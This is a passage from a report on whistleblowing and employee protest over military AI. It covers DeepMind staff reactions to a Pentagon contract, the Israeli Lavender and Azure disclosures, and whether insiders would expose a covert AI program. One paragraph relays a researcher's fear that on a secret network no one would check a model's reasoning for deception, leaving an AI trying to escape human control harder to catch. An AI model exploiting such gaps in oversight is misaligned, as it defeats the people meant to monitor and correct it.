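Liguori had joined DeepMind in 2023 and worked on routing electricity through power grids more efficiently. She signed the April letter and told Bloomberg that management mainly answered such concerns by asking staff to trust it to sign good contracts. The day after the deal became known, she stopped working, using sick leave and holiday. In October she told the BBC she felt "ashamed to work at Google".

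Liguori objected to what Google was already doing. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) contrasts her with the researchers who had recently quit over fears that AI might one day turn against humanity. She said Google was going to help kill people and make it easier to escalate war. She also thought the race to deploy AI agents would do net harm in today's society, a concern that went beyond weapons but did not depend on anyone losing control of a future system.

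Turner worried about both military use and loss of human control. As a safety researcher, he feared that on a secret network, nobody with the right training would check a model's written reasoning for signs that it was deceiving its users. A system trying to escape human control would be harder to catch there, and it would be close to powerful officials. His case shows that one contract can worry both people who oppose military use and people who fear loss of control, even though they may disagree about much else.

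Kirsch told the BBC that Google seemed to have no right to veto the Pentagon's uses and only a limited view of them. The BBC also reported that other staff had left or were preparing to leave, but gave no total. Fortune's *Sudden shakeup at Google DeepMind* (2026) reported that Dean left Google in August, but his departure doesn't show that he left over the contract.

The four known resignations amount to one for every 250 of the roughly 1,000 signatures, compared with about one for every 330 over Maven. Given the unnamed others, the true rate for 2026 is probably higher. Employees who objected strongly enough to sign seem to have been at least as ready to quit as in 2018, but a much smaller share of the company signed. Kirsch and Liguori left almost six months after the contract, and a count in early May would have missed all four resignations.

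### The lifetime ban on criticism

Kirsch and Liguori both disclosed that their agreements contained non-disparagement clauses barring them from criticizing DeepMind for the rest of their lives. Kirsch published the wording on 21 October and said it had no exemption for disclosures protected by whistleblowing law. He had formally raised the problem in September but said nothing came of it, according to IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag*.

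After Liguori's interview, some current employees in Britain found the same clause in their own contracts. Dozens discussed it on an internal messaging platform, and some posted an emoji reading "1984". On 30 October a Google executive told staff that the company would not enforce the clause against people who left. A few days later a spokesperson said Google had removed the lifetime part of the clause for new hires, and by 1 December it was considering changing existing contracts too, according to *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026).

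British law already voids any term that stops a worker from making a protected disclosure, such as a report of a crime or a danger to health and safety. But one employee told the Washington Post that an unenforceable clause could still intimidate people. The Future of Life Institute gave Google 9 out of 10 that summer for exempting safety reports from such agreements, and the clause casts doubt on that score. Google staff, like OpenAI staff in 2024, got their company to retreat quickly by exposing its employment terms, but Google's military contract remained in force.

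### The union drive at DeepMind

Reports of the coming deal also prompted DeepMind staff in London to seek union recognition. In an April vote, 98 percent of the Communication Workers Union members who took part backed asking Google to recognize that union and another, Unite, as representatives of at least 1,000 employees. The result is weak evidence of what the rest of the office thought.

Computer Weekly's *Google AI workers vote to unionise over IDF and US military tech* reports that the workers wanted Google to end the use of its AI by Israel and the US military, restore its old pledge on weapons and surveillance, create an independent ethics body and let individuals refuse projects on moral grounds. In The National's *Google workers demand union recognition over AI for Israeli military* (2026), a DeepMind developer said staff might discuss a "research strike", in which they would stop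 improving Gemini.

Talks about voluntary recognition failed. On 12 November the two unions applied to the Central Arbitration Committee, a government body that settles such disputes, for a ballot that would bind the company. Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026) reports that a union official accused Google of treating the matter as a box-ticking exercise, while Google said it had listened to supporters and opponents and acted in good faith. Steinhorn wrote on 1 December that about 1,200 employees would vote soon.

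Even a victory might not give DeepMind's UK staff a say over military contracts. Semafor's *UK Google DeepMind staff vote to unionize* (2026) notes that UK law limits union influence to matters such as working conditions. Organizers say DeepMind's lawyers would confine negotiations to holiday pay and hours. A right to refuse particular projects might be easier to present as a working condition than a veto over the company's customers. It would also let some objectors stay who would otherwise resign.

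### Why staff had less leverage than in 2018

Google gave in to employee protests over Project Maven within two months. But in 2026 it signed the classified contract, then told staff in a memo that it "proudly" worked with the US military.

| | Maven, 2018 | Classified contract, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Signers | About 4,000, or 4.7% of Alphabet's staff | About 1,000, or 0.5% |
| Known resignations | About 12 | 4, and an unknown number of others |
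| Other suppliers | More than a dozen defense firms offered to take over | Seven other technology companies had agreements by 1 May |
| Google's policy on AI weapons | No published ban at first; a pledge in June | Pledge removed in February 2025 |
| Outcome | Google let the contract lapse | Google signed and defended the contract |

One explanation is the labor market. Laura Nolan, who resigned over Maven, told the reporter Beatrice Nolan that layoffs and cost-cutting had weakened employees across the industry. This may be true of Google as a whole, but it doesn't fit the evidence on AI researchers well. DeepMind employees told Steinhorn that the company had made no layoffs in years and was worried about losing people. OpenAI's safety team approached Turner, who turned it down. *Google accused of paying employees to do nothing*, in Tom's Hardware, describes how DeepMind has used long notice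 periods and non-compete agreements to keep staff from joining rivals. A company would be unlikely to pay people not to work if it could easily replace them. But these terms also make it harder to leave, since a researcher may have to wait before starting another job.

The presence of rival suppliers is a better-supported explanation, but it cannot explain the change alone, because other firms were also willing to replace Google in 2018. By April 2026, however, OpenAI and xAI had already accepted similar terms, and the Pentagon had punished Anthropic for refusing them. If Google had refused too, it could have lost more than one contract. Nobody has published evidence that fear of punishment determined Pichai's decision, though Geoffrey Hinton speculated in 2025 that a similar fear lay behind Google's decision to drop its weapons pledge.

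Google also stood to gain far more than in 2018. It now shares a cloud contract worth up to $9 billion with three other companies, and The Next Web estimates the market for classified AI at tens of billions of dollars. The value of the April deal is not public.

Google's policy had changed before the letter. When the company withdrew from the JEDI competition in 2018, it could cite its new AI principles, and employees could hold it to them. By 2026 it had removed the promises employees would have needed to do so again. The change was probably as much a result of Google's decision to seek military work as a cause of the later contract. Google still kept some limits. In February 2026 it withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon contest to build controls for drone swarms after an internal ethics review, although it officially cited a lack of resources.

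An earlier episode suggests that staff were losing influence before the Pentagon began threatening AI companies. In May 2024, nearly 200 DeepMind employees, about 5 percent of its workforce, asked the company to end its military contracts. Google took no decisive action, according to TechRadar's *Google DeepMind workers protest over US military and defense contracts*. The pledge against AI weapons was still in force at the time.

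There is also some evidence that weaker internal communication handicapped the 2026 protest. Google closed many mailing lists after Maven, and the anonymous DeepMind researcher said some colleagues had not even heard of the April letter. But the remaining channels were still useful. Turner posted in one for DeepMind staff, noted which colleagues reacted with a heart, and privately asked them to sign his petition. Timing was probably a bigger handicap. In 2018 employees had months to campaign against a contract already under way before Google decided whether to renew it, whereas in 2026 their letter reached Pichai on the day Google apparently signed.

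The New York Times reported in March 2026 that some Pentagon officials hesitated to rely on Google because it had abandoned Maven after the 2018 protest. The brief that Dean and others signed for Anthropic added to their doubts. Employees had evidently made Google look like a less dependable supplier, even though they could no longer persuade it to refuse the work.

Earlier dismissals may have discouraged some employees from joining the protests. Google fired 28 employees in 2024 after protests against Project Nimbus, its cloud contract with Israel. A third of the early signers in April withheld their names, and Liguori told the BBC that colleagues were "scared of retaliation". This is good evidence that some employees were afraid, but it does not show how many stayed silent because of the dismissals.

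## Insiders who disclosed military uses of AI: the Israeli cases

In Israel, intelligence officers have told journalists how the army used AI to choose whom to bomb in Gaza, and other insiders have revealed that an intelligence unit stored Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's servers. Unlike the protesters at Google, these people had an inside view of secret military operations. Of the cases in the record, theirs come closest to disclosing a national program.

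### The officers who described Lavender

On 3 April 2024 the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham published an account of a targeting system called Lavender in +972 Magazine, which Israeli and Palestinian journalists run, and in its Hebrew sister site, Local Call. Six Israeli intelligence officers who had served during the war in Gaza and taken part in using AI to generate targets had spoken to him.

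In a later interview, +972 Magazine's *Uncovering the inner workings of an AI genocide*, Abraham relayed his sources' account of how Lavender worked. The software scanned data on more than two million residents of Gaza and rated how likely each person was to belong to the military wing of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. The army then set a threshold and treated anyone rated above it as a suspected militant.

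*'Lavender'* (Abraham, 2024) reported that the system marked as many as 37,000 people, and their homes, for possible air strikes in the first weeks of the war. Officers knew that it made errors in about 10 percent of cases, which would be 3,700 people if the rate held for the whole list. An officer normally spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorizing a bombing, only to confirm that the target was male. At that speed, one person could review the whole list in about 206 hours.

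A second system, "Where's Daddy?", tracked the suspects so that the army could bomb them once they entered their family homes. The Pakistani newspaper Dawn reported that, according to two of the sources, the army in those weeks permitted the deaths of up to 15 or 20 civilians for each junior operative.

The officers' disclosures were far more specific than anything the AI researchers who resigned over safety had released. The officers named two systems and gave the length of the list, the error rate and the rules for approving a strike. But they used Lavender and are not known to have built it, so they could say more about its effects than its design. In a covert program that trained a prohibited model, the builders would be the ones who knew the important facts.

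### Why the officers talked

In GIJN's *+972 and Local Call*, Abraham describes two kinds of source. Some joined or rejoined the intelligence services after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, soon came to believe they were taking part in atrocities, and wanted other Israelis to know. Others saw nothing wrong with what they had done and were happy to describe it. Abraham places many of his sources between the two, and he has not said where the six officers fall.

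Only the first kind are whistleblowers, but the second kind also disclosed secrets. A treaty body could learn from the second kind too, because an engineer who approves of a program, or doesn't know that it breaks an agreement, might mention it to someone who knows that it does. This is less likely if the program's managers have told her that its existence is secret.

Abraham approached most of his sources himself, often through a chain of acquaintances, and some told him they had never thought of talking to a journalist. Military service is compulsory in Israel, so many Israelis have seen the army from inside. Abraham also shares a language and nationality with the people he calls. "I have a good Israeli accent, I'm not threatening," he told a conference in 2025. A foreign inspector would have neither advantage, and a secret AI laboratory would have far fewer former staff to call.

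### What the army denies

The Israeli army told the Guardian, which had received the officers' accounts before publication, that it does not use any AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether a person is one. It said that what the journalists called a system was "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence and did not contain a list of confirmed operatives whom it could attack. It also said that analysts had to check each target independently and that commanders had to weigh the expected harm to civilians in each strike. The army rejected the claim that it had a policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes.

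Some of this is compatible with what the officers said. The army described its rules, while the officers described what they and their colleagues did, and soldiers under pressure may not follow rules. *Expedient or Reckless* (2024), a commentary on the international law blog Opinio Juris, calls the two accounts "at least partially consonant". In both accounts, software gathered and sorted intelligence before a person made a decision. The legal question is how carefully that person examined the result.

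On other points the two sides' accounts cannot both be true. A program that rates every resident for likely membership of Hamas is much more than a database. In November 2023 the army acknowledged "the use of automatic tools to produce targets at a fast pace", according to an article in the AI Incident Database. Israel National News' *Netanyahu demands investigation into participants in NAZA film* reports that in 2026 the army said AI had "never independently selected targets". That wording does not exclude software that proposes people for an officer to approve, which the army had appeared to rule out two years earlier.

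Outsiders cannot confirm the accounts, because the sources are anonymous and the army has not opened its systems to inspection. Fortune (2024) noted that it could not verify them. Abraham says that when he has only testimony, he wants at least three sources for a claim and often has four or five. He adds that the New York Times later confirmed the figure of 20 civilians. The army probably used software to suggest individuals as targets. It is less certain how cursory the human checks were across the whole army, because six officers could have seen only part of it.

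Other evidence about these tools came from material already public rather than from willing insiders. Yossi Sariel, who commanded Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence agency, published a book in 2021 under the initials Y.S., in which he called for a machine that could produce thousands of targets in wartime. Human Rights Watch (2024) also used data on Gaza's residents that had appeared online, apparently by mistake, to examine an army tool for monitoring evacuations.

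### The censor and the threat of prosecution

None of the six officers is publicly known to have been punished, but the danger to people like them grew in the autumn of 2026. In September, Abraham and Rachel Szor premiered *NAZA*, a documentary named after the Hebrew acronym for collateral damage, at the Venice Film Festival. In it, 24 digitally masked people speak about the killing of civilians and an AI-powered targeting system. The filmmakers describe them as soldiers, mostly from intelligence units. They stayed anonymous because they feared reprisals, according to *Netanyahu cere anchetarea penală a militarilor care apar în documentarul „NAZA”*, a HotNews.ro article that carries a report by the Spanish news agency EFE.

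On 11 October Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked the attorney general, the army's chief of staff and the head of the domestic security service to identify and prosecute the film's participants. According to The Times of Israel's *Netanyahu demands criminal probe of soldiers who testified in film*, he accused them of spreading a "false" libel and of revealing top secret information. The two accusations could apply to different parts of the film, but hardly to the same claim. The three officials had not responded when JNS's *Netanyahu calls for criminal investigation against ‘NAZA’ film participants* appeared. It is unknown whether the 24 include any of the six officers who described Lavender.

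In a 17-page rebuttal, the army denied the film's allegation that it had approved a strike it expected to kill 500 civilians, and questioned the reliability of the anonymous speakers. In *Netanyahu calls for criminal investigation into soldiers who appeared on NAZA film*, Berman quotes the army's complaint that the speakers mostly described "limited, initial stages" of the intelligence work rather than how commanders plan and approve strikes. That caution reasonably applies to any insider whose work is compartmentalized.

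Israel does prosecute people over leaks. In June 2026, prosecutors charged Jonatan Urich, a senior adviser to Netanyahu, with transmitting classified information with intent to harm state security, over an army intelligence document that had reached the German newspaper Bild (The Times of Israel, *PM’s aide Urich built AI tool to monitor media, causing security breach*). The leak apparently helped Netanyahu's case in a political dispute, so even powerful allies may not protect someone who discloses secrets.

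Unlike American journalists, Israeli journalists must also submit articles with new security information to a military censor, who can delete passages or ban the whole article. The law forbids them to reveal what the censor removed. In 2023 the censor blocked 613 articles and interfered with more than 2,700 others, and Local Call's editor Meron Rapoport says both figures more than doubled in 2024. Since +972 submits its investigations for review, the state had a chance to stop the Lavender report and let at least some of it through. A government hiding a treaty violation would probably block such a report, and the insider would then need a journalist abroad.

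### The phone calls on Microsoft's cloud

In August 2025 the Guardian, +972 and Local Call reported that Unit 8200 kept a huge archive of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. They had interviewed 11 people from Microsoft and Israeli intelligence and obtained a cache of internal Microsoft documents.

The arrangement went back to late 2021, when Sariel met Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella. *Microsoft Azure allegedly enables indiscriminate mass surveillance of the Palestinian population* (Davies and Abraham, 2025) reports that Sariel won Nadella's support for a customized, separate area within Azure. The unit used it to store recordings of millions of calls made each day in Gaza and the West Bank, because the army's own servers could not hold so much. Sources in the unit said that the recordings had helped the army find bombing targets in Gaza, and Human Rights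 Watch (2025) adds that the authorities reportedly used them to blackmail or detain people in the West Bank. OECD's *Microsoft Cloud and AI Tools Used in Israeli Mass Surveillance* (2025) classes the case as an AI incident because the unit analyzed the calls with AI, although most of the leaked information concerned storage.

Microsoft denied knowing what the data was, according to TRT World's *Israel uses Microsoft to store "a million calls an hour"* (2025). On 15 August it opened an external inquiry that it called "urgent", Davies and Abraham reported in *Microsoft launches investigation into alleged Israeli military surveillance using Azure* (2025). A review in May had found no evidence that the army had used the company's technology to harm people in Gaza.

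This time Microsoft told Israeli officials that the unit had broken its terms of service and withdrew the technology behind the archive, according to Davies and Abraham (2025), in *Microsoft terminates Israeli military's access to technology*. The news came on 25 September, 50 days after the first report. Microsoft said its ongoing review had "found evidence that supports elements of the Guardian's reporting". It did not end its other work for the Israeli military. The Guardian also reported that the unit had moved the archive off Microsoft's servers within days of the first article, so the army probably kept the recordings even though the disclosure led it to lose a supplier.

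Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, thanked the Guardian and said that some of the newspaper's sources were outside the company and knew things Microsoft could not look up without breaking its privacy promises to customers. Microsoft's documents showed what the company had agreed to provide, while the intelligence sources explained what was in the recordings and how the army used them. An inspector looking for a prohibited training run might likewise need both the supplier's records, to show how much computing power a customer had used, and someone on the project, to explain what it was used for.

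The insiders who leaked remain unidentified, and no penalty against them is known, but Microsoft punished employees who protested openly. In April 2025 it dismissed Ibtihal Aboussad, who had interrupted its fiftieth-anniversary event, and cut short the notice period of Vaniya Agrawal, who had done the same. In August it dismissed four more employees after protests at its headquarters, including two who had joined a sit-in in Smith's office. Microsoft cited serious breaches of company policy. None of these employees is known to have disclosed anything secret.

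Outsiders also used the disclosures to complain to a regulator. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties filed a complaint with Ireland's Data Protection Commission alleging that Microsoft's processing of the data had facilitated war crimes, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. The regulator would have to decide whether Microsoft broke data protection law.

### Project Nimbus

Google's dispute over Israel began with Project Nimbus, a cloud contract it shares with Amazon. The contract is worth about $1.2 billion and was public from the start. Google said Nimbus was not for military workloads, but Biddle describes it as giving advanced AI tools to Israel's military and its top weapons manufacturers. Sofia Liguori later cited Nimbus as one of her reasons for leaving DeepMind.

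On 16 April 2024 employees held sit-ins at Google offices in New York and in Sunnyvale, California, where they occupied the office of the head of Google Cloud. Police arrested nine people. Google dismissed 28 employees the next day and about 20 more the following week, saying each had taken part in disrupting the workplace. Some denied this, and dozens complained to the US labor regulator that the company had retaliated against lawful protest.

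A month later, almost 200 DeepMind employees sent their leaders the letter against military contracts. They wrote that it was not about any particular conflict, but they cited reports that Google was selling AI to the Israeli military through Nimbus. They asked the company to investigate, end military users' access to DeepMind's technology and set up a body to prevent such use in future. The letter reached the press in August, when signers said they had received no meaningful reply. No signer is known to have lost a job over it. The letter relied on press reports, which suggests that the signers knew little more about Nimbus than the public did.

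Even Google may not have been able to find out everything. According to an internal document described by The Intercept in May 2025, the contract called for a team of Israeli nationals with security clearances inside Google, who could receive information from the Israeli government that they were not allowed to share with their employer. The Guardian and its partners later reported, from leaked Israeli government documents, that the contract also barred Google and Amazon from suspending service over a breach of their usual terms. If so, a disclosure like the one about Unit 8200 might not have led Google to suspend services, as Microsoft did.

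The Washington Post reported in February 2026 that a former Google employee had filed a complaint with the Securities and Exchange Commission about a support request that Google received in July 2024 from an Israeli military email address. The sender wanted Gemini to get better at recognizing objects such as drones and soldiers in aerial video. The complaint said that Google's staff helped, although the company's principles then still ruled out AI for weapons, and that Google had therefore misled investors. Google replied that it had given only standard help-desk advice, to an account that spent less than a few hundred dollars a month on AI.

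That former employee used the most readily available lawful route, as OpenAI's anonymous whistleblowers had in 2024. This route would not work against a program in a government laboratory, because the laboratory has no investors.

### The three cases compared

| | Lavender | Microsoft's cloud | Google's work for Israel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose secret | The Israeli army's | Microsoft's and the army's | Mainly Google's; the protesters revealed none |
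| Protection | Military secrecy law | Company rules for the documents, secrecy law for the officers' accounts | Company rules |
| Anonymous or named | Anonymous | Leakers anonymous, protesters named | Many protesters named; complainant not named in the press |
| Recipient | Press, after military censorship | Press | Management, the press and a US regulator |
| Known penalty | None for the six; calls to prosecute the film's 24 speakers | None for the leakers; dismissal for protesters | About 50 dismissals over the sit-ins; none known for the complainant |

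None of these insiders is known to have gone to a court. But according to the host of +972's podcast, Abraham's reporting has been used in legal efforts against Israel at The Hague, so the information reached international bodies indirectly.

The known penalties fell on people who revealed little or nothing. Leaking is not necessarily safer than protesting, because although an employer has to find an anonymous source first, a source who is found would face much worse than the dismissal a protester risks. But these cases show that an insider can disclose a military secret and remain hidden for years. That matters to someone deciding whether to speak, and a treaty body that wanted informants would have to protect them at least as well as a careful journalist can.

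### Use in war and breach of an agreement

The Israeli cases don't show what share of insiders disclose what they know. Six officers talked to Abraham about Lavender, but nobody outside the army knows how many people worked with it, and Abraham has not said how many he approached or how many turned him down. If 600 people knew what the six knew, 1 percent of them talked to him; if 6,000 did, 0.1 percent talked. The 11 sources on Microsoft's cloud are just as hard to interpret, because reporters did not say how many worked for the company. These cases establish that some people with access to military secrets will talk, but a treaty designer cannot use them to estimate how many witnesses a program needs before one is likely to talk.

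The insiders also came forward late. The report on Lavender appeared almost six months after the war began, when the army had already carried out the strikes the report described. Unit 8200 had been storing calls on Azure since 2022, more than three years before the public learned of it. A training run may last only a few months, so with a similar delay, a treaty body might get proof of a violation only after the prohibited model existed.

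The Lavender sources who felt guilty had seen the results of their work or had helped to kill people themselves. A researcher on a secret training run might see only a rising test score. Perhaps no one would have died, and the harm the agreement was meant to prevent might still seem remote or doubtful to her. She would have to care about the broken promise itself or about a danger she could only predict.

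The effect of a disclosure also depends on its audience. Abraham found that much of the mainstream Israeli media treated Lavender as impressive technology, while the reaction abroad was shock. Citizens who fear a rival state might likewise welcome news of a secret AI program, and an insider who hoped they would stop it could be disappointed.

The sources who felt guilty wanted to inform their fellow citizens, and probably few of them would have agreed to help a foreign government. But by talking to an Israeli journalist, they informed foreign governments too. Similarly, an insider who would never contact an international inspector might talk to a reporter from her own country, and the inspector could read the article. This requires a press that is free to publish the article, and the press is least likely to be free in the states where a covert program would be easiest to hide.

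## What the record predicts about exposing a secret national AI program

No AI treaty is in force yet, so the closest evidence on whether insiders would expose a breach comes from the acts in the table. They are listed roughly from the least to the most personal sacrifice.

| Act | Number of people | Share of workforce | Secrecy of what they revealed | Penalty | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
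| Signing the Maven letter, 2018 | About 4,000 | 4.7% of Alphabet | Nothing secret | None known for signing | Google let the contract lapse |
| Signing the letter backing Anthropic's limits, 2026 | Nearly 900 | On 28 February, 0.3% of Alphabet and at least 0.9% of OpenAI | Nothing secret | None known | Both companies signed Pentagon contracts |
| Signing the letter against classified work at Google, 2026 | About 1,000 | 0.5% of Alphabet | Nothing secret | None known | Google signed the contract |
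| Signing the "right to warn" letter, 2024 | 13, of whom 4 worked at OpenAI | Roughly 0.5% of OpenAI | Nothing secret | None known | Companies met some of the demands |
| Refusing to build Google's air gap, 2018 | 9 | Unknown | Nothing secret | None known | Google postponed or reduced the feature |
| Resigning over Maven, 2018 | About 12 | 0.014% of Alphabet | Company business | Loss of a job | As for the Maven letter |
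| Resigning over Google's classified contract, 2026 | 4 known | 0.002% of Alphabet | Terms of employment | Loss of a job | Google kept the contract |
| Resigning over safety, 2024 to 2026 | 8 who gave reasons | Unknown | Mostly opinions; one lawful account of security flaws | Loss of a job, sometimes of shares | Publicity; uncertain effect on the labs |
| Leaking the terms of Google's classified contract, 2026 | At least 1 | Unknown | Company confidential | None known | Google kept the contract |
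| Describing the archive on Microsoft's cloud, 2025 | 11 | Unknown | Company confidential and military secrets | None known | Microsoft withdrew the technology |
| Describing Lavender, 2024 | 6 | Unknown | Military secrets | None known | Shock abroad; denials from the army |
| Reporting a breach of an AI treaty to a foreign body | 0 | None | State secrets | Probably prison | No case |

Within a single dispute, participation falls steeply as the personal sacrifice grows. There were about 330 signatures for each resignation over Maven, and about 250 for each known resignation over Google's classified contract. At OpenAI, 93 people had signed the letter backing Anthropic's limits by 28 February 2026, and one is known to have resigned over the company's own agreement with the Pentagon. None of the people who resigned in these disputes broke the law.

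The record shows which acts are rarer than others, but extending this trend to state secrets would not give a reliable rate of disclosure. If the ratio of resignations to disclosures matched the ratio of signatures to resignations over Maven, about one worker in 2.3 million would disclose a military secret. Israel's intelligence services would then probably have produced no sources, yet six officers described Lavender. A person who resigns is certain to lose her job, but an anonymous source faces consequences only if somebody identifies him. Some of the officers had also helped to kill people, while Google's engineers feared uses of their work that they couldn't see.

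### What the treaty proposals ask of insiders

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 ways to check that countries are not doing forbidden AI research. It ranks whistleblowers first among the methods for finding covert projects, based on an informal judgment of costs and benefits. Whistleblowing proposals differ in how much they require of the insider and how well they would protect her.

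The most detailed terms for protecting informants are in the draft agreement that Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley. Under it, the United States and China would lead a coalition of states. The agreement would protect anyone who reported an actual or planned violation in good faith, including officials, contractors and suppliers, as well as their families and close associates. Governments would have to keep them from being dismissed, threatened, prosecuted or imprisoned. Contracts that forbade such reports would be void, and mistreating an informant would itself violate the agreement.

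No existing law on AI whistleblowers offers this much. But a government hiding a prohibited program has little reason to respect the clause on informants, who would therefore depend mainly on help from other states. The draft would have the parties offer asylum or humanitarian protection, provide travel documents and coordinate secure transit. As precedents, a 1949 US law allowed the admission of up to 100 defectors a year with their immediate families, and a 1992 law provided up to 750 visas for scientists from the former Soviet Union.

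The draft also provides for confidential reporting channels, which informants could use anonymously. The coalition's technical body would run them, but the same article requires that body to pass all the information it receives, unfiltered, to the United States and China. An American or Chinese engineer's report would therefore reach the government she was reporting. The body would also have to protect her identity, but in a small project the content of a report could reveal who wrote it.

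Acting on the report could be just as difficult. A short-notice inspection would require consensus on an Executive Council whose first members would be the United States and China, so either could apparently block an inspection of its own site. Each could still use its intelligence services to investigate the other.

Baker and colleagues propose a more practical way to make contact. The state would regularly send relevant employees to a nearby building that the inspectors have secured, since encrypted messages are little help to someone who works in front of a camera or on a compromised computer. Everyone would stay for the same length of time, so a person with something to report would not stand out. There, an employee could check her employer's declarations on a computer whose screen neither government's representative could see. Both sides would agree in advance on what she was allowed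 to say, so that she could describe a violation without handing over models or code.

This could work well at a known company with a secret team inside it. If managers held some staff back or sent impostors, the visitors would have another deception to report. It would work much less well for a separate hidden laboratory, because nobody there would be on the visitors' list, and the people on it might never have heard of the laboratory.

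Answering an inspector's questions takes less courage than whistleblowing, because the inspector approaches the insider. Someone who would never volunteer information might find it hard to lie convincingly when asked. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rates both interviews and whistleblower programs as highly feasible within a year, and recommends interviewing people in neutral places with guarantees of safety. The MIRI draft would let the researcher's own government oversee the interview to prevent misconduct. An official in the room might protect the researcher from foreign pressure, but she would be unlikely to reveal a secret program in front of him.

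Rewards are harder to transfer from domestic law. Scher and colleagues base their proposal on the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which pays informants 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects and has paid more than $2 billion since 2010. A government that broke a treaty would probably pay no fine, so the money would have to come from the treaty body or another state. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that rewards could look like paying citizens to defect. Some insiders would find that insulting, and prosecutors would raise it in court.

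Scher also wants national leaders to announce that taking part in covert AI development is a serious offense, even if a superior orders it. He cites a 1973 directive in which the CIA's director, James Schlesinger, ordered all employees to report activities outside the agency's charter. A leader running a covert program could make such an announcement insincerely, but it would still have some value because an informant could say that she had followed her own government's public instructions.

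### An argument in five premises

The case for relying on insiders can be set out as five premises:

1. Some AI workers would object to a secret breach of the agreement.
2. Some of those objectors would be inside the program.
3. They would know that the program broke the agreement.
4. They could reach a channel that was safe enough to use.
5. At least one of them would accept the cost.

If all five are true, someone will disclose the program. They are not equally well supported.

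**The record leaves little doubt that objectors exist.** More than 1,100 people signed "Pacing the Frontier", the 2026 letter asking the US government to act, and serving researchers at two labs have said in public that AI could kill everyone. A treaty body needs only a few people who are concerned about a hidden training run, and the safety resignations show that such people have held senior posts. Many who signed the largest protests may see nothing wrong with a hidden run, since those protests concerned weapons and surveillance.

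**Some would be inside the program.** This is less certain, because worried people tend to avoid this kind of work, as the nine Google engineers did, or leave, as Coxon did. Managers would also vet candidates and prefer those who feared a rival state more than AI. Aschenbrenner's case shows that a person can take the dangers of AI very seriously and want a secret national project for that reason.

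But a government can't be too selective when few people have the skills. Scher and colleagues say the leading AI companies have about 5,000 researchers. They also cite David Luan, who ran Amazon's lab for general AI and estimated that he would trust fewer than 150 people with the computing budget for a frontier model.

If 10 percent of qualified people would seriously consider reporting a breach, and screening and self-selection removed nine out of ten of them, a program of 500 would still employ five or six. These figures are invented, but they show that selection has to be extremely good to exclude them all. People also change their minds after they join, as some of Abraham's sources did.

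**They would know.** Secrecy and compartmentalization make this doubtful for many staff. At Google, an ordinary company, most employees outside the cloud division did not hear of Maven for five months. Managers of a covert program could also falsely tell staff that the work was permitted. The MIRI draft makes such a lie easier to believe, because it allows less intrusive inspection of sensitive military sites. An engineer who never saw an inspector might assume that her government had agreed to some other arrangement.

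Clear rules would help expose a secret program. The same draft would ban any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. A technician who installed thousands of chips at an unmarked site would have good reason to be suspicious, even if she knew nothing about the research. Baker and colleagues list many other possible witnesses, including builders, maintenance and security staff, chip suppliers, accountants and lawyers. Few of them could prove a violation, but together they might know enough to justify an inspection.

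The rules would help least with research on better algorithms. Scher cites a study which found that about half of the innovations used in two leading models took the equivalent of fewer than eight H100s to develop. A team could do such work without exceeding the limit on chips. Whether the work broke the agreement would depend on how the treaty body classified it, and a junior member of the team might reasonably misjudge that.

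The premise that workers could reach a safe channel is the weakest one for a hidden laboratory. OpenAI dismissed three researchers in a dispute over their contacts with outside safety experts, although it had authorized some of those contacts. People in a secret program would face more surveillance and have no authorized outside contacts.

The Lavender sources show that unofficial channels can work, since the state had not publicly identified any of them more than two years later. But they spoke to a journalist from their own country who could publish there. Staff confined to a remote site in a closed state might have to wait to speak until their government let them travel abroad, if it ever did. A safe channel also doesn't guarantee a report. In the Amsterdam experiment, students could report anonymously in the next room, and about one in eleven did.

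**At least one worker would accept the consequences.** Kokotajlo risked about $1.7 million in shares to keep his freedom to criticize OpenAI, and Coxon gave up his Anthropic shares, but neither man faced prison or exile. Nobody from a frontier lab is known to have disclosed classified information, so the evidence for this premise has to come from the cases of Israeli officers and whistleblowers in other fields.

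Managers could also make disclosure look like treason by saying that the rival was already cheating and citing secret intelligence that staff could not check. The insider would then believe that her report might leave her country defenseless against a more dangerous program elsewhere. In the survey of federal employees, where the wrongdoing was mostly waste, people who put more weight on loyalty were somewhat less likely to report it.

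Some features of a treaty breach, however, would favor disclosure. In 2018 and 2026, Google's employees were arguing about a lawful contract, and officials could reply that elected governments decide how to defend the country. In a covert breach, the government would have broken a public promise. If it had written the agreement into domestic law, the program would also be illegal at home. An insider who thought the work could kill everyone would be protecting her family and country by reporting it, so patriotism could support disclosure.

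These considerations would probably make objectors more willing to report a secret program than an ordinary military contract, though they matter less to someone who doubts the danger. We cannot tell from the record whether most people would report the more serious wrong despite the heavier penalty, but a treaty body needs only one person to do so.

### How the odds change with numbers

A program can keep a violation secret only if every insider who knows about it stays silent. Suppose *n* insiders know, and each has an independent chance *p* of disclosing it in a given year. The chance that one insider stays silent for the year is 1 − *p*, so the chance that all of them do is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The chance of at least one disclosure is therefore 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Over three years, the exponent becomes 3*n*.

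The five premises help show what determines *p*. Because *n* counts only people who know about the breach, *p* depends on whether such a person objects, has a usable channel and accepts the consequences. If 5 percent of them seriously objected, 20 percent of those had a channel they trusted and 10 percent of those spoke in a given year, *p* would be 0.1 percent. If those shares were 1, 10 and 10 percent, *p* would be 0.01 percent. No study has measured any of these shares for AI workers, so the values of *p* in this table are illustrations, not estimates.

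| Knowing insiders | *p* = 0.1%, one year | *p* = 0.1%, three years | *p* = 0.01%, one year | *p* = 0.01%, three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 39% | 78% | 5% | 14% |
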